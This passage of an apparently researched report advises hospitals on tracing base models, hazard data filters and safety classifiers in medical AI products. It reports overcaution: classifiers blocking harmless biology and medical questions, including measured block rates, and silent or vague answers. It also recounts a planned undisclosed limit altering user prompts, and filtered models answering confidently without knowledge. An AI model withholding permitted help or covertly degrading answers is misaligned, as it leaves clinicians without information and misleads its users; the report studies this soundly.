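Wei did not say which released models Anthropic had filtered. Another participant in the discussion wrote that the company had filtered some CBRN data for Claude Opus 4. By this account, Anthropic hoped to keep the model's abilities below the level at which its policy requires stricter safeguards, but could not show that it had succeeded. The account is plausible, but a hospital should confirm it with Anthropic before relying on it.

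O'Brien also gave a reason to expect hazard filters mainly in open-weight models. Once people download such a model, its developer can't block dangerous requests to it. If that expectation holds, a medical system built on an open-weight model would be more likely to lack facts about toxins and pathogens. This is mostly a prediction so far, because gpt-oss is the only open-weight model in the table with a published hazard filter.

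He also suggested that a developer could serve both groups of users by training one base model on filtered data and offering it in two versions. Most people would get the filtered version, while registered specialists such as biologists would get a version trained further on the removed text. A hospital would then have to ask which version its supplier had bought.

### Medical systems and the models beneath them

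The base model of an open medical model is usually easy to identify because the developers name it. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes Google's MedGemma, which is built on Gemma 3. Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, and Me-LLaMA, from a Yale-led team, are both built on Llama 2.

Versions of a medical model can have similar names but different bases. HuatuoGPT-o1, from researchers in Shenzhen, has some versions built on Llama 3.1 and others built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Chinese company Baichuan trained its medical model Baichuan-M1 from scratch but built Baichuan-M2 on Qwen2.5, so a hospital running M2 can't rely on information about M1's training data.

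A medical system that moved from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, a 2026 model, would also need a new trace, because Google states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model.

| Medical system | Base model | What the base's developer reports filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron (2023) | Llama 2 | Personal information only |
| Me-LLaMA (2024) | Llama 2 | Personal information only |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (2024) | Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, depending on the version | Llama: harmful and adult sites, personal information. Qwen: low-quality text |
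| MedGemma 27B (2025) | Gemma 3 | Unsafe utterances, personal and sensitive data |
| Baichuan-M2 (2025) | Qwen2.5 | Low-quality text |
| OpenEvidence (as of April 2026) | Not identified | Cannot be traced |

None of the open medical models in this table has a base with a published hazard filter. Two are built on Llama 2, and Meta's account is good evidence that no hazard filter was used for it. The others are listed as "not stated". The Llama 2 models have the clearest record, but they are also the oldest, and a hospital buying a system in December 2026 is unlikely to want one.

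The base model is harder to identify in commercial products. One widely discussed example is OpenEvidence, a search and question-answering service for clinicians. In *OpenEvidence*, a personal assessment for doctors and trainees in Louisiana, Paragi (2026) describes six functions under the brand, including literature search, note-taking and billing codes. These functions may not share a model, so a hospital would have to trace the model behind each one it uses.

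Paragi describes a central model that passes each question to the most suitable of more than 160 specialised models. He covers the cloud provider and the web framework but does not name a base model. He also notes that nobody has published an independent audit of the architecture.

According to the same assessment, OpenEvidence trains its core AI only on licensed medical texts and not on the public internet. If that were true of every model in the system, a general developer's hazard filter would be irrelevant, and the hospital would only need to ask how OpenEvidence chose its texts. But Paragi also writes that the company uses licensed content for retrieval and not to train a competing AI platform. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the models learned language from other text.

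The collection's small size also makes training from scratch unlikely. OpenEvidence searches about 35 million publications. Even if each were a full paper of 7,000 tokens, the total would be 245 billion tokens, less than half of what O'Brien and colleagues used for their small models. GPT-6 Astra's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. OpenEvidence may well have trained smaller models on medical text alone, but a general model probably writes at least some of its answers, and the hospital would need the company to tell it which one.

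OpenAI both supplies ChatGPT for Clinicians and develops its base model, so the hospital has only one company to question. It still needs to know the model version, because OpenAI has made a specific statement about gpt-oss but only a general one about GPT-6 Astra. UpToDate Expert AI, ClinicalKey AI and Doximity's assistant are named after a reference work or a company, so their names don't identify the base model. For these products, the buyer has to start by asking the supplier in writing which base model it uses.

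A supplier could also filter the medical text it adds, though none of the suppliers discussed here is known to have reported doing so. Descriptions of medical training data usually list what went in. For example, *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) lists patient records, question-and-answer pairs and medical images for MedGemma 27B. Such a list doesn't show whether anyone removed papers on toxins beforehand. It would be odd for a medical supplier to remove them on purpose, but it could use a public collection that already lacks them.

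### What US rules require until 28 December 2026

US rules on health software come close to requiring the information a hospital needs, but they are about to change. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about that tool. These "source attributes" cover who built the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it works and its known limits.

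The list of attributes, which the software company Health Samurai reproduces on its website, includes "exclusion and inclusion criteria that influenced the training data set". A rule that removes documents about toxins is an exclusion criterion in the ordinary sense. The developer of a record system might reply that the attribute covers only its own training data and not the pretraining data of a base model it bought elsewhere, so a hospital should ask about both.

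According to ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024), the developer of a record system is responsible only for tools that it supplies itself. If a hospital buys an assistant from another company, that developer doesn't have to fill in the attributes, even when the assistant's output appears in the patient's record. The rules therefore would not cover many of the products in question, including a service that doctors sign up for on their own.

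For some attributes, a developer may also answer that the information isn't available and cannot be recreated. ONC's example is a published risk score whose original data the developer never had. A company that builds on a closed model could plausibly say the same about pretraining. ONC required developers to describe how they had tested a tool, but it set no standard that the tool had to meet.

The rules also require certified software to let selected users record source attributes for tools from other companies and add attributes that are not on ONC's list. A hospital could therefore add fields to a tool's record for the base model, its version and the developer's statement on hazard filtering.

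ONC has now withdrawn most of this. Its HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven more. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that developers will no longer have to display or update the source attributes of predictive tools, or carry out the related risk management.

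*Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026. The old requirements still apply in early December, so a hospital that uses certified software should save its source attributes before the end of the month.

ONC's reasons included the cost to developers and clinicians rarely opening the information during care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts the point about clinicians but argues that the main readers were the people who buy software and check its safety. For hazard filters, this is the better argument, because a purchasing committee has time to study how a developer selected its training data and a doctor treating a paralysed patient does not.

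### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places two relevant duties on developers of general models. Article 53 requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training, using a standard form. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Enforcement began a year later, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

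The form is a poor way to find out whether a developer filtered hazardous material from its training data. Developers use it to describe where the text came from, how they respect copyright and how they remove illegal content. Scientific papers on botulinum toxin are legal, so a developer can remove them and still complete every required part without mentioning it. The natural place to mention it is an optional box for other information about data processing, which Google left empty for Gemma 4 and OpenAI filled in with "N/A" for GPT-6 Astra.

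Even when developers do give answers, they often include little detail. The AI Accountability Lab graded most of the summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It had trouble finding many of them, and it criticised phrases such as "may use" because readers can't tell from them whether the company did anything. Google's description of what its filtering "may" involve has the same problem.

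The other duty, which is more promising, requires developers to give companies that build on their models documentation about the training data, including its source and how they curated it. A hazard filter is part of curation, so a medical supplier has good grounds to ask about one. But the Act gives this right to the company that builds on the model. A hospital that only buys the finished product has to get the information through its supplier, and the contract should say that the supplier may pass it on.

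Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. The exemption therefore covers the smaller open models that medical builders like to retrain, though their developers must still provide the public summary.

A medical builder can also become responsible for its own summary if it retrains a model heavily enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Most medical fine-tuning would fall far below this.

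### What to put in a contract

After 28 December, a US hospital will depend mainly on what its supplier agrees to. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every model update. For hazard filters, a hospital should add some more specific terms:

- the name and version of every model that helps to write an answer, including any that the system uses only for some questions
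- each developer's statement on hazard filtering, with its date, or written confirmation that there isn't one
- whether the supplier filtered its own medical text, or started from a collection that someone else had filtered
- notice before a base model changes, with enough time to repeat the hospital's tests
- permission to test the product on poisonings and dangerous infections and to keep the results

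The supplier may not know whether its base model had a hazard filter, because a company that pays to use a closed model often knows little beyond the developer's public statement. If the supplier asked the developer and it declined to answer, a written record of that is still useful, because the hospital then knows that further paperwork won't help.

### Tracing one system as far as the record goes

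Suppose an emergency department is considering an assistant that suggests diagnoses, and the supplier says it runs on MedGemma 27B. The department wants to know whether filtering could have removed information about botulism that the model needs.

**From the product to MedGemma.** The hospital asks for the exact version, since Google has released more than one model under the name MedGemma 27B. Google offers MedGemma for research and development and does not present it as ready for clinical use, so the supplier must have adapted or at least tested it, and should explain how. If the supplier trained the model further, the hospital also needs a description of the data it used.

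Google names Gemma 3 as MedGemma's base model. The medical data Google added includes patient records and question-and-answer pairs, but the hospital can't tell from this whether any of the data concerned botulism.

**The model Gemma 3 was distilled from.** Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Gemma 3's knowledge therefore depends partly on the larger model and on whether Google filtered it, so the hospital has to look for the filtering history of both models.

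For Gemma 3, Google reports filtering for unsafe utterances, personal information and other sensitive data. "Unsafe" could mean insults and threats, or it could include instructions for making a toxin. "Other sensitive data" most naturally means private details about people, but it could also cover hazardous science.

The EU summary might have helped, but Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, so Google doesn't have to publish one for it until August 2027. The Gemma 4 summary covers a separate model. Even if Google used the same filters for both, that summary wouldn't show whether they removed material on toxins or pathogens, because it mentions only pornographic, violent and child-abuse material by name.

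The hospital knows the base model and has an official statement about filtering, but the public record doesn't show whether Google removed text on botulism. The correct entry in its file is "hazard filter not stated", with the date and the documents the hospital checked. It would be wrong to write "unfiltered", although a supplier might be tempted to.

The supplier can ask Google whether the base model was filtered, and meanwhile the hospital can ask the model about botulism. If the model correctly explains the antitoxin and the need to call the health department, whether it was filtered matters much less for that disease. If it doesn't, the hospital has found a dangerous gap, but the cause could be filtering, too little training text on a rare illness, or the limits of a 27-billion-parameter model.

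## Refusals and blocked answers that medical products inherit or add

A product built on a closed model can fail to deliver facts about botulinum antitoxin that the model has learned. Anthropic's models are an example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and differ in their safeguards. Fable is open to anyone and blocks some biology requests, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations and allows more of them. If Mythos answers a question that Fable blocks, the block can't be due to missing knowledge. The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gaps between their scores to Fable's safeguards.

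### How a botulism question can fail on the way

Suppose an emergency doctor tells an assistant that a patient has double vision, slurred speech and weakness spreading down from the face, and asks whether this is botulism and how to get the antitoxin. One company, the vendor, sells the assistant, and another, the supplier, runs the closed model it uses.

The vendor's software first adds standing instructions to the question, and often the patient's record and documents it has looked up. An instruction to avoid detailed advice about poisons could produce an answer that lacks detail. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, and badly worded instructions could presumably make a model too cautious with legitimate ones.

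The supplier's safety classifier then checks the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A research paper on botulinum toxin might trigger one, even if the doctor asked only about drooping eyelids. Anthropic advises users to edit their message and try again, but a doctor can't edit a paper the assistant fetched in the background.

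If the request passes the classifier, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training. This seems to be uncommon in Claude models. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, so the classifier is the more likely obstacle. In other models, refusal training alone can block harmless questions. The refusal-trained model that Lee and colleagues tested had no classifier but declined many ordinary virology questions.

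The supplier also checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, explains that an answer can be blocked partway through and tells vendors to discard the unfinished text. If a vendor leaves that text on the screen, a doctor treating organophosphate poisoning might see a recommendation for atropine without the instruction to double the dose every five minutes, and take it for complete advice.

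The vendor decides what the doctor sees when a request is blocked. If the classifier blocks it at the start, Anthropic returns an ordinary response with no text, the label "refusal" and usually a category, such as "bio". The vendor's software can explain this to the doctor, display a meaningless error message, or send the question to another model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically, but a vendor has to set it up, and until then the doctor gets no answer to the blocked question.

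According to Anthropic's billing guide, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals carry the same "refusal" label, but the category identifies the classifier responsible for a block. A hospital could ask its vendor to record the category, since that is the easiest way to learn whose safeguard stopped a question.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, in the company's assessments, the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions, including medical ones, went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

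An update in August cut the number of biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results should now mostly stay with Fable 5, and Anthropic promises health professionals more support on clinical tasks. But it still sends requests it considers dual-use, such as those about virology and toxicology, to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar classifiers on Opus 5.5. Opus 5 does not switch to another model for biology or chemistry questions, though it has its own safeguards.

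A doctor's question about botulism concerns both symptoms, which Anthropic allows, and a toxin, which it may not allow. The published rules don't settle whether such a question is permitted. The same is true of questions about atropine for a nerve-agent casualty or the choice of antibody for Ebola.

Doctors may get nearly as good an answer after a fallback to Opus 5. HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations that doctors wrote about clinical work, and a language model grades the answers against set criteria. Fable 5.1 scored 74.2% with its classifiers and fallback switched on, while Opus 5 scored 73.4% and the earlier Fable 5 scored 68.9%. These scores are averages across all kinds of clinical tasks, so a large gap on a handful of poisoning cases would barely change them. Still, a hospital has more reason to worry that a vendor never set up the fallback than about the quality of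 Opus 5's answers.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in describing its life sciences access programme. It calls its approach to dual-use cases conservative and says its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. It doesn't say how often this happens, and the statement is about researchers, so it is only indirect evidence about doctors.

A vendor can run Google's open-weight MedGemma itself, without any Google classifier, though the model may still refuse some requests because of its training. A vendor that uses Google's closed Gemini models would have to ask Google the same questions that customers of Anthropic or OpenAI would have to ask those companies.

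### Whether hospitals get different settings

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched healthcare products in January 2026. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools*, reports that Anthropic added connections for insurance checks, billing codes, provider verification and PubMed searches. Anthropic presents Claude for Healthcare as a way to use Claude for medical purposes through products that are ready for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. These features deal with privacy and paperwork and do not loosen restrictions on questions about toxins.

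Suppliers offer looser settings, but designed them for researchers. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its most capable models, with more permissive biology safeguards, for internal research and development. An assistant in an emergency department hardly fits that purpose, so a university hospital might qualify on behalf of its laboratories and still have the standard safeguards on its wards. OpenAI limits its programme to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety, security and intended use before granting access.

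A hospital should assume it has the standard safeguards unless the supplier confirms otherwise in writing. Even these may differ between customers. Anthropic says it uses "account trust signals", among other things, to refine its safeguards, but it doesn't list the signals. It also made the August update on its own platform first, and the versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. For a while, two hospitals with assistants built on Fable 5 could have had quite different block rates because their vendors used different clouds.

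### How often safeguards block legitimate questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an unnamed author, is the most detailed measurement, though it is small. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the exam that O'Brien and colleagues used to check general knowledge. The author put the questions one at a time to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and counted how many Fable 5 blocked.

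| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 |

The classifier blocked harmless medical questions, including one on which senses detect chemicals and one on how muscles recover after hard exercise. It also blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions, so it was apparently responding to biology in general rather than to danger.

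With only fifteen questions per subject, the true rate for college medicine could plausibly lie anywhere between 30% and 75%. But other testers found similar results at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology questions. Artificial Analysis, another tester, saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of tasks in a broad set of ten tests, mostly on science questions.

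All of these figures predate the August update. The 85% cut can't have applied evenly across subjects, because Anthropic still means to block much of virology and toxicology. An even cut would have lowered the rate for college medicine from 53% to about 8%. Medicine in general has probably improved by more than the average, and those two subjects by less. Someone could check this in an afternoon by rerunning the original test on the current models, since it needed only 120 questions and a short program.

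None of these tests had a toxicology category or included a question about treating a poisoned patient. Virology is the nearest substitute. Fable 5's classifier blocked 73% of virology questions at launch. Lee and colleagues' refusal-trained model declined 48% without answer options and 58% with them. These figures are high enough to justify testing a product, but they can't be used to estimate how it will perform because they come from a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced and a research model that no hospital uses.

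### How a low average can hide a high rate

A medical product can wrongly block few questions overall but a large share of those about toxicology. Suppose a vendor reports that its product wrongly blocks 0.1% of questions, toxicology makes up 0.5% of the questions clinicians ask, and every wrong block falls there. Out of 100,000 questions, 500 are about toxicology and 100 are wrongly blocked, so the product wrongly blocks one toxicology question in five.

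In general, the rate for one subject is the overall rate, multiplied by the share of wrong blocks that fall on that subject, and divided by the subject's share of all questions. With the same 0.1% and 0.5%, the result depends heavily on how concentrated the blocks are:

| Share of wrong blocks that fall on toxicology | Toxicology questions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (spread evenly over all questions) | 0.1% |
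| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% |

The numbers are invented, and the last row is the worst case, but real blocks do cluster. In the MMLU test, all 43 blocks fell on four of the eight subjects. Even a classifier for biological and chemical hazards that works well should produce a pattern like this, because it makes its mistakes in the same subjects it has to screen.

A general trial of the product would easily miss the problem. A hospital that tried 1,000 questions drawn at random from everyday use would expect one wrong block, and about 37% of the time it would see none. If the product wrongly blocked one in five toxicology questions, testing 30 of them would almost certainly reveal the problem.

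The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's claim about its own classifiers. The company charges customers for most biology requests that the classifiers block, even when the model has written nothing, and justifies this by the low volume of false positives in that category as of September 2026. That volume could be low even if the classifiers wrongly block a large share of the legitimate requests about a subject that few customers ask about.

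Anthropic's *System Card* counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to make it. If Anthropic classes a question about nerve-agent treatment as dual-use toxicology, blocking it doesn't count, even though it is a false refusal for the doctor who asked. A hospital that asks a supplier for a false-positive rate should also ask which questions the supplier considers legitimate.

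### Which failures a clinician would notice

| What the product does | What the clinician sees | Would the clinician notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | A notice and no answer | Yes |
| Switches to a weaker model and labels it | A full answer with another model's name | Probably, if the label is clear |
| Switches silently | An ordinary answer | Hardly ever |
| Gives a vague answer | General advice with something left out | Only by knowing what is missing |

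When a medical product openly refuses to answer, the doctor loses about a minute. If the patient has botulism, the refusal may even be a fairly good outcome, because the doctor has to phone the health department anyway.

A vague answer can do more harm than a refusal. If it gives sound general advice but leaves out the antitoxin, a doctor who has never seen botulism has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The same answer could come from a model that withholds this information or from one that never learned it, and only a well-designed test can distinguish them.

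Whether users are told about a switch between models depends largely on the vendor. Anthropic's apps show a notice and the name of the model that answered. Vendors also receive that name but choose whether to display it, so hospital staff may not see a switch that Anthropic considers visible, even if nobody meant to hide it.

Once a conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, Anthropic can send follow-up questions straight to that model for about an hour. No classifier has blocked these follow-ups, so their answers lack the usual fallback marker, although the response still names the model. A vendor that counts only the markers will underestimate how much of its advice comes from the weaker model.

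Anthropic briefly planned a silent limit on a subject other than biology. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that Fable 5 would be less effective at helping to develop competing AI models, and that users would not be notified. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, the methods included altering the user's prompt, and Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after a furious response. Customers could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the plan. If a medical vendor limited answers about poisons in a similar way without disclosing it, the limit might go undetected for much longer.

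### The case for safeguards that suppliers can change

Suppliers have a good argument that a block is better than a gap in the model's knowledge, because they can correct a classifier without retraining the model behind it. This is one reason Anthropic prefers classifiers to filtering. The best evidence is the August update, in which Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. This took several weeks. Putting missing facts back into a model requires further training, which a vendor that uses a closed model usually can't do itself.

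Suppliers can also lift a block for some users and keep it for everyone else. In Mythos, a single set of parameters serves both groups. A verified poison centre could in principle get full answers about nerve agents right away from a model that would still refuse the general public.

Suppliers are able to verify users, but so far they have done so mainly for researchers. Anthropic could extend verification to hospitals with little technical effort, but it is harder to check that a request comes from a clinician when the assistant belongs to another company. Until a supplier offers this, the doctor with the botulism patient benefits only from improvements to the standard classifier and has no say in when they come.

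Because a classifier is easy to correct, a supplier that discovers a new way around its safeguards can also tighten it overnight, without changing the model's name or version. A hospital that tested its assistant in September can't assume that it behaves the same way in December. The contract should require notice of changes to the safeguards as well as the base model, and the hospital should repeat a short set of toxicology questions about once a month.

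The fallback also needs testing under load, because many doctors would ask about the same agent within the same hour during a mass poisoning. If the weaker model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal instead of an answer, and it warns vendors to reserve enough capacity.

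## Whether medical training restores knowledge the base model lacks

A supplier can rewrite a classifier in a few weeks, but a model that never learned about botulinum antitoxin needs further training to gain that knowledge. Continued pretraining on medical papers can provide it if the papers state the facts often enough. Fine-tuning on questions and answers mostly changes how a model uses facts it has already learned. "Medical training" can mean either, so a hospital should ask the supplier which kind it used and on what text.

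### What question-and-answer training adds

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model scored low on WMDP-Bio simply because it lacked exam practice, since their filter might have removed many multiple-choice exams along with the biology. They fine-tuned a filtered model and an unfiltered one on 98,764 exam questions, after using the blocklist to remove any that might teach the target subject.

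| WMDP-Bio without easily guessed questions (% correct) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Filtered model (weak filter) | 33.9 | 35.8 |

Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten. The filtered model evidently knew how to take the test but lacked the facts. The practice also lowered both models' MMLU scores by two to three points.

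Because of the blocklist, this result doesn't show what happens when the questions contain the missing facts. But an ordinary set of medical questions may not contain them either. Medical exams cover so many conditions that even a very large set might include only a few questions on botulism and none on Bundibugyo virus.

### An experiment that removed medicine itself

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medicine as a whole, much more than a hazard filter would, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web pages. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because models of this size can't show any truly dangerous ability but can learn some medicine, which exams can measure. The results are best read as showing what a thoroughly filtered model can do before anyone tries to restore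 the missing knowledge.

The researchers counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, virology and infectious disease as medicine, but not public health or epidemiology. A page on reporting outbreaks of a disease could therefore stay in the training data when a page on treating it was removed.

Researchers compared a filter that drops whole documents with two that act on single tokens. The first token filter, "removal", replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The second, "masking", lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them.

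Rathi and Radford measured how much filtering reduced a model's ability to predict medical text. They divided the computing power used to train the filtered model by the smaller amount an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. This ratio grew with model size. For the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 with the document filter and more than 7,000 with token removal.

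The two penalties differ so much because medical facts are spread across most of the documents, with only about 23% containing no medical tokens. A document filter leaves in the medical mentions scattered through the documents it keeps. It also removes a lot of harmless text, since only half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical. Hazard filters such as O'Brien and colleagues' drop whole documents, so the smaller penalty is the better guide to their effect.

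The researchers then fine-tuned their largest models on about 122,000 general multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models still scored close to chance on questions from the US medical licensing exam and Indian medical entrance exams. As in O'Brien and colleagues' test, the models had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions but still didn't know the subject. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and didn't lower scores in other sciences or the humanities.

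### Fluent answers without the facts

The researchers also gave these models ordinary chat training on 460,000 examples, then asked them common health questions and had a stronger model grade the answers. Correctness fell at least tenfold with token filtering (the paper gives both 10-fold and 20-fold) and fell less with document filtering.

One of the printed examples happens to be about botulism. When asked how adults usually get it, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with *Clostridium botulinum*. The others answered as follows:

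- **Document filter:** food poisoning from *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and fungal toxins, with advice to avoid raw meat and eggs
- **Token masking:** bullying, peer pressure and social media
- **Token removal:** a condition in which cell division produces a new, larger cell

Readers would not act on the second or third answer. The first is more dangerous because it has the right general subject and reads like a health leaflet. None of the three models refused or hedged. Chat training had taught them to produce text in the form of an answer, and they did so whether or not they had the relevant knowledge.

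A builder might add the missing facts to the question set, but training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate on those it already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on short factual questions and varied the share whose answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly than the familiar ones, and its mistakes on facts it had known before increased roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar examples it learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

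Those questions tested general knowledge, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with questions about antidotes. Still, the result is a good reason to teach new facts through continued pretraining, and to use questions and answers after the model has learned those facts.

A builder who can't supply the missing facts could at least train the model to respond that it lacks them. Rathi and Radford tried to train their models to refuse medical questions but answer all others. The token-removal model learned this well, and refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model learned it badly, and refused general questions nearly as often as medical ones. Hospitals are most likely to encounter document filters, so this result is discouraging for them. A medical product would also need to refuse questions about the toxins it lacks knowledge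 of while still answering other medical questions, which is a finer distinction than the one tested.

### How much text brings a subject back

The main evidence on whether training restores missing facts comes from tests of how well a filter withstands an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues then trained their filtered models on the papers that had served as examples of text to remove, going through them twice for a total of about 305 million tokens. This restored only part of the removed knowledge, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio. The same amount of training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of it.

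The result on unrelated text may be the more useful of the two for developers of medical AI, because training on a large medical corpus that doesn't cover a particular toxin will probably not give the model any new knowledge of it.

The figure in *DETER* looks very different. Its filtered models, which had up to about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of PubMed papers to catch up with an unfiltered model. That is roughly twenty papers of the length O'Brien and colleagues used. The models almost certainly didn't learn medicine from so little text.

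The difference lies in what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while the *DETER* experiments measured how well a model predicts the next word of a PubMed paper. The unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so journal articles were fairly unfamiliar to it too. A filtered model can therefore catch up partly by learning the usual style of such articles. If a supplier reports that its model now predicts medical text as well as any other, that doesn't show that the model knows specific facts, such as the antidote to a toxin.

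Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the target papers to make them false and trained models on them, hoping to plant wrong beliefs. This training often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. A modest rise after medical training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything true.

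The type of filter also affects how much retraining a model needs. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning. The document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as much retraining text as the unlearning model to match an unfiltered model's predictions, and the token-removal model needed about 13 times as much. The extra training step in *DETER* raised the requirement about twentyfold over document filtering for the largest model. If developers of general models adopt token removal or the *DETER* step, those who build medical models on them will need more retraining text to restore the missing knowledge.

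### Adding virology to a model that lacks it

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents the most encouraging evidence. It tests a method called GRAM, which stores knowledge of sensitive subjects in small add-on modules inside the model. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model does so only some of the time. If the developer deletes the module, the model behaves much as if it had never seen those papers.

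The main model had 800 million parameters. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each module added about 49 million parameters.

The researchers compared each version with a standard model trained on everything, using a "compute ratio". A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 0.5 means the version does as well as the standard model did halfway through its training. The model scored close to 1 on a module's subject when that module was switched on, and did about as badly as a model trained on filtered data when it was off. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

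A second method in the same study resembles what developers of medical models do. The researchers trained a base model without the four subjects, then trained an add-on for each subject, mixing in general text so that the model kept its other abilities. This worked about as well as GRAM. So about 40 million tokens of virology, 0.25% of the general text, were enough to bring a filtered model close to one trained on virology from the start.

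This result is more convincing than the twenty papers in *DETER*. The standard model had trained on the same virology papers, and the general text included scientific papers from other fields, so neither side gained much from being familiar with the style of a paper. When Roland and colleagues retrained filtered models on only about half a million tokens of a missing subject, the models recovered some but not all of the lost ability.

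But these scores also measure text prediction. None of the models had chat training, and the researchers did not ask them how to treat a patient. The separately trained add-ons also performed worse when the researchers switched on all four together, whereas GRAM's modules combined well. This matters because an emergency department would want toxicology and virology in the same system.

When the study's researchers labelled only half the training text, filtered models still reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. A poorly filtered base model may therefore lack little knowledge that medical training would need to restore.

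### One filtered base, two versions

Kyle O'Brien has proposed making a general and a specialist version of one filtered model, which depends on restoring the removed knowledge to the specialist version. That version would learn from the removed text first, then receive chat training. Roland and colleagues' results support the first step, at least for small models.

Rathi and Radford also expect developers to be able to put dual-use material back at a reasonable cost, because they found that filters have most of their effect early in training. When they started filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective. They tested different start times for filtering but did not test putting the text back, so their expectation is a plausible guess.

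The developer of the base model still has the text it removed and is unlikely to publish it. An outside medical builder would therefore have to work out what was missing and find replacements, probably without a full description of the filter.

In a blog post on the GRAM research, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues give the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that gets a model with advanced virology knowledge, while everyone else gets the model without it. A hospital or poison centre could be another such customer. The researchers worked with Anthropic, but they state that the company has not applied the method to its production models, so hospitals cannot request the virology module yet.

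### How real medical training compares

Real medical models have trained on far more text than any of these experiments used. Meditron trained on about 48 billion tokens of medical papers, abstracts and guidelines, and Me-LLaMA trained on 129 billion tokens, including some general text.

| Training | Amount of text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
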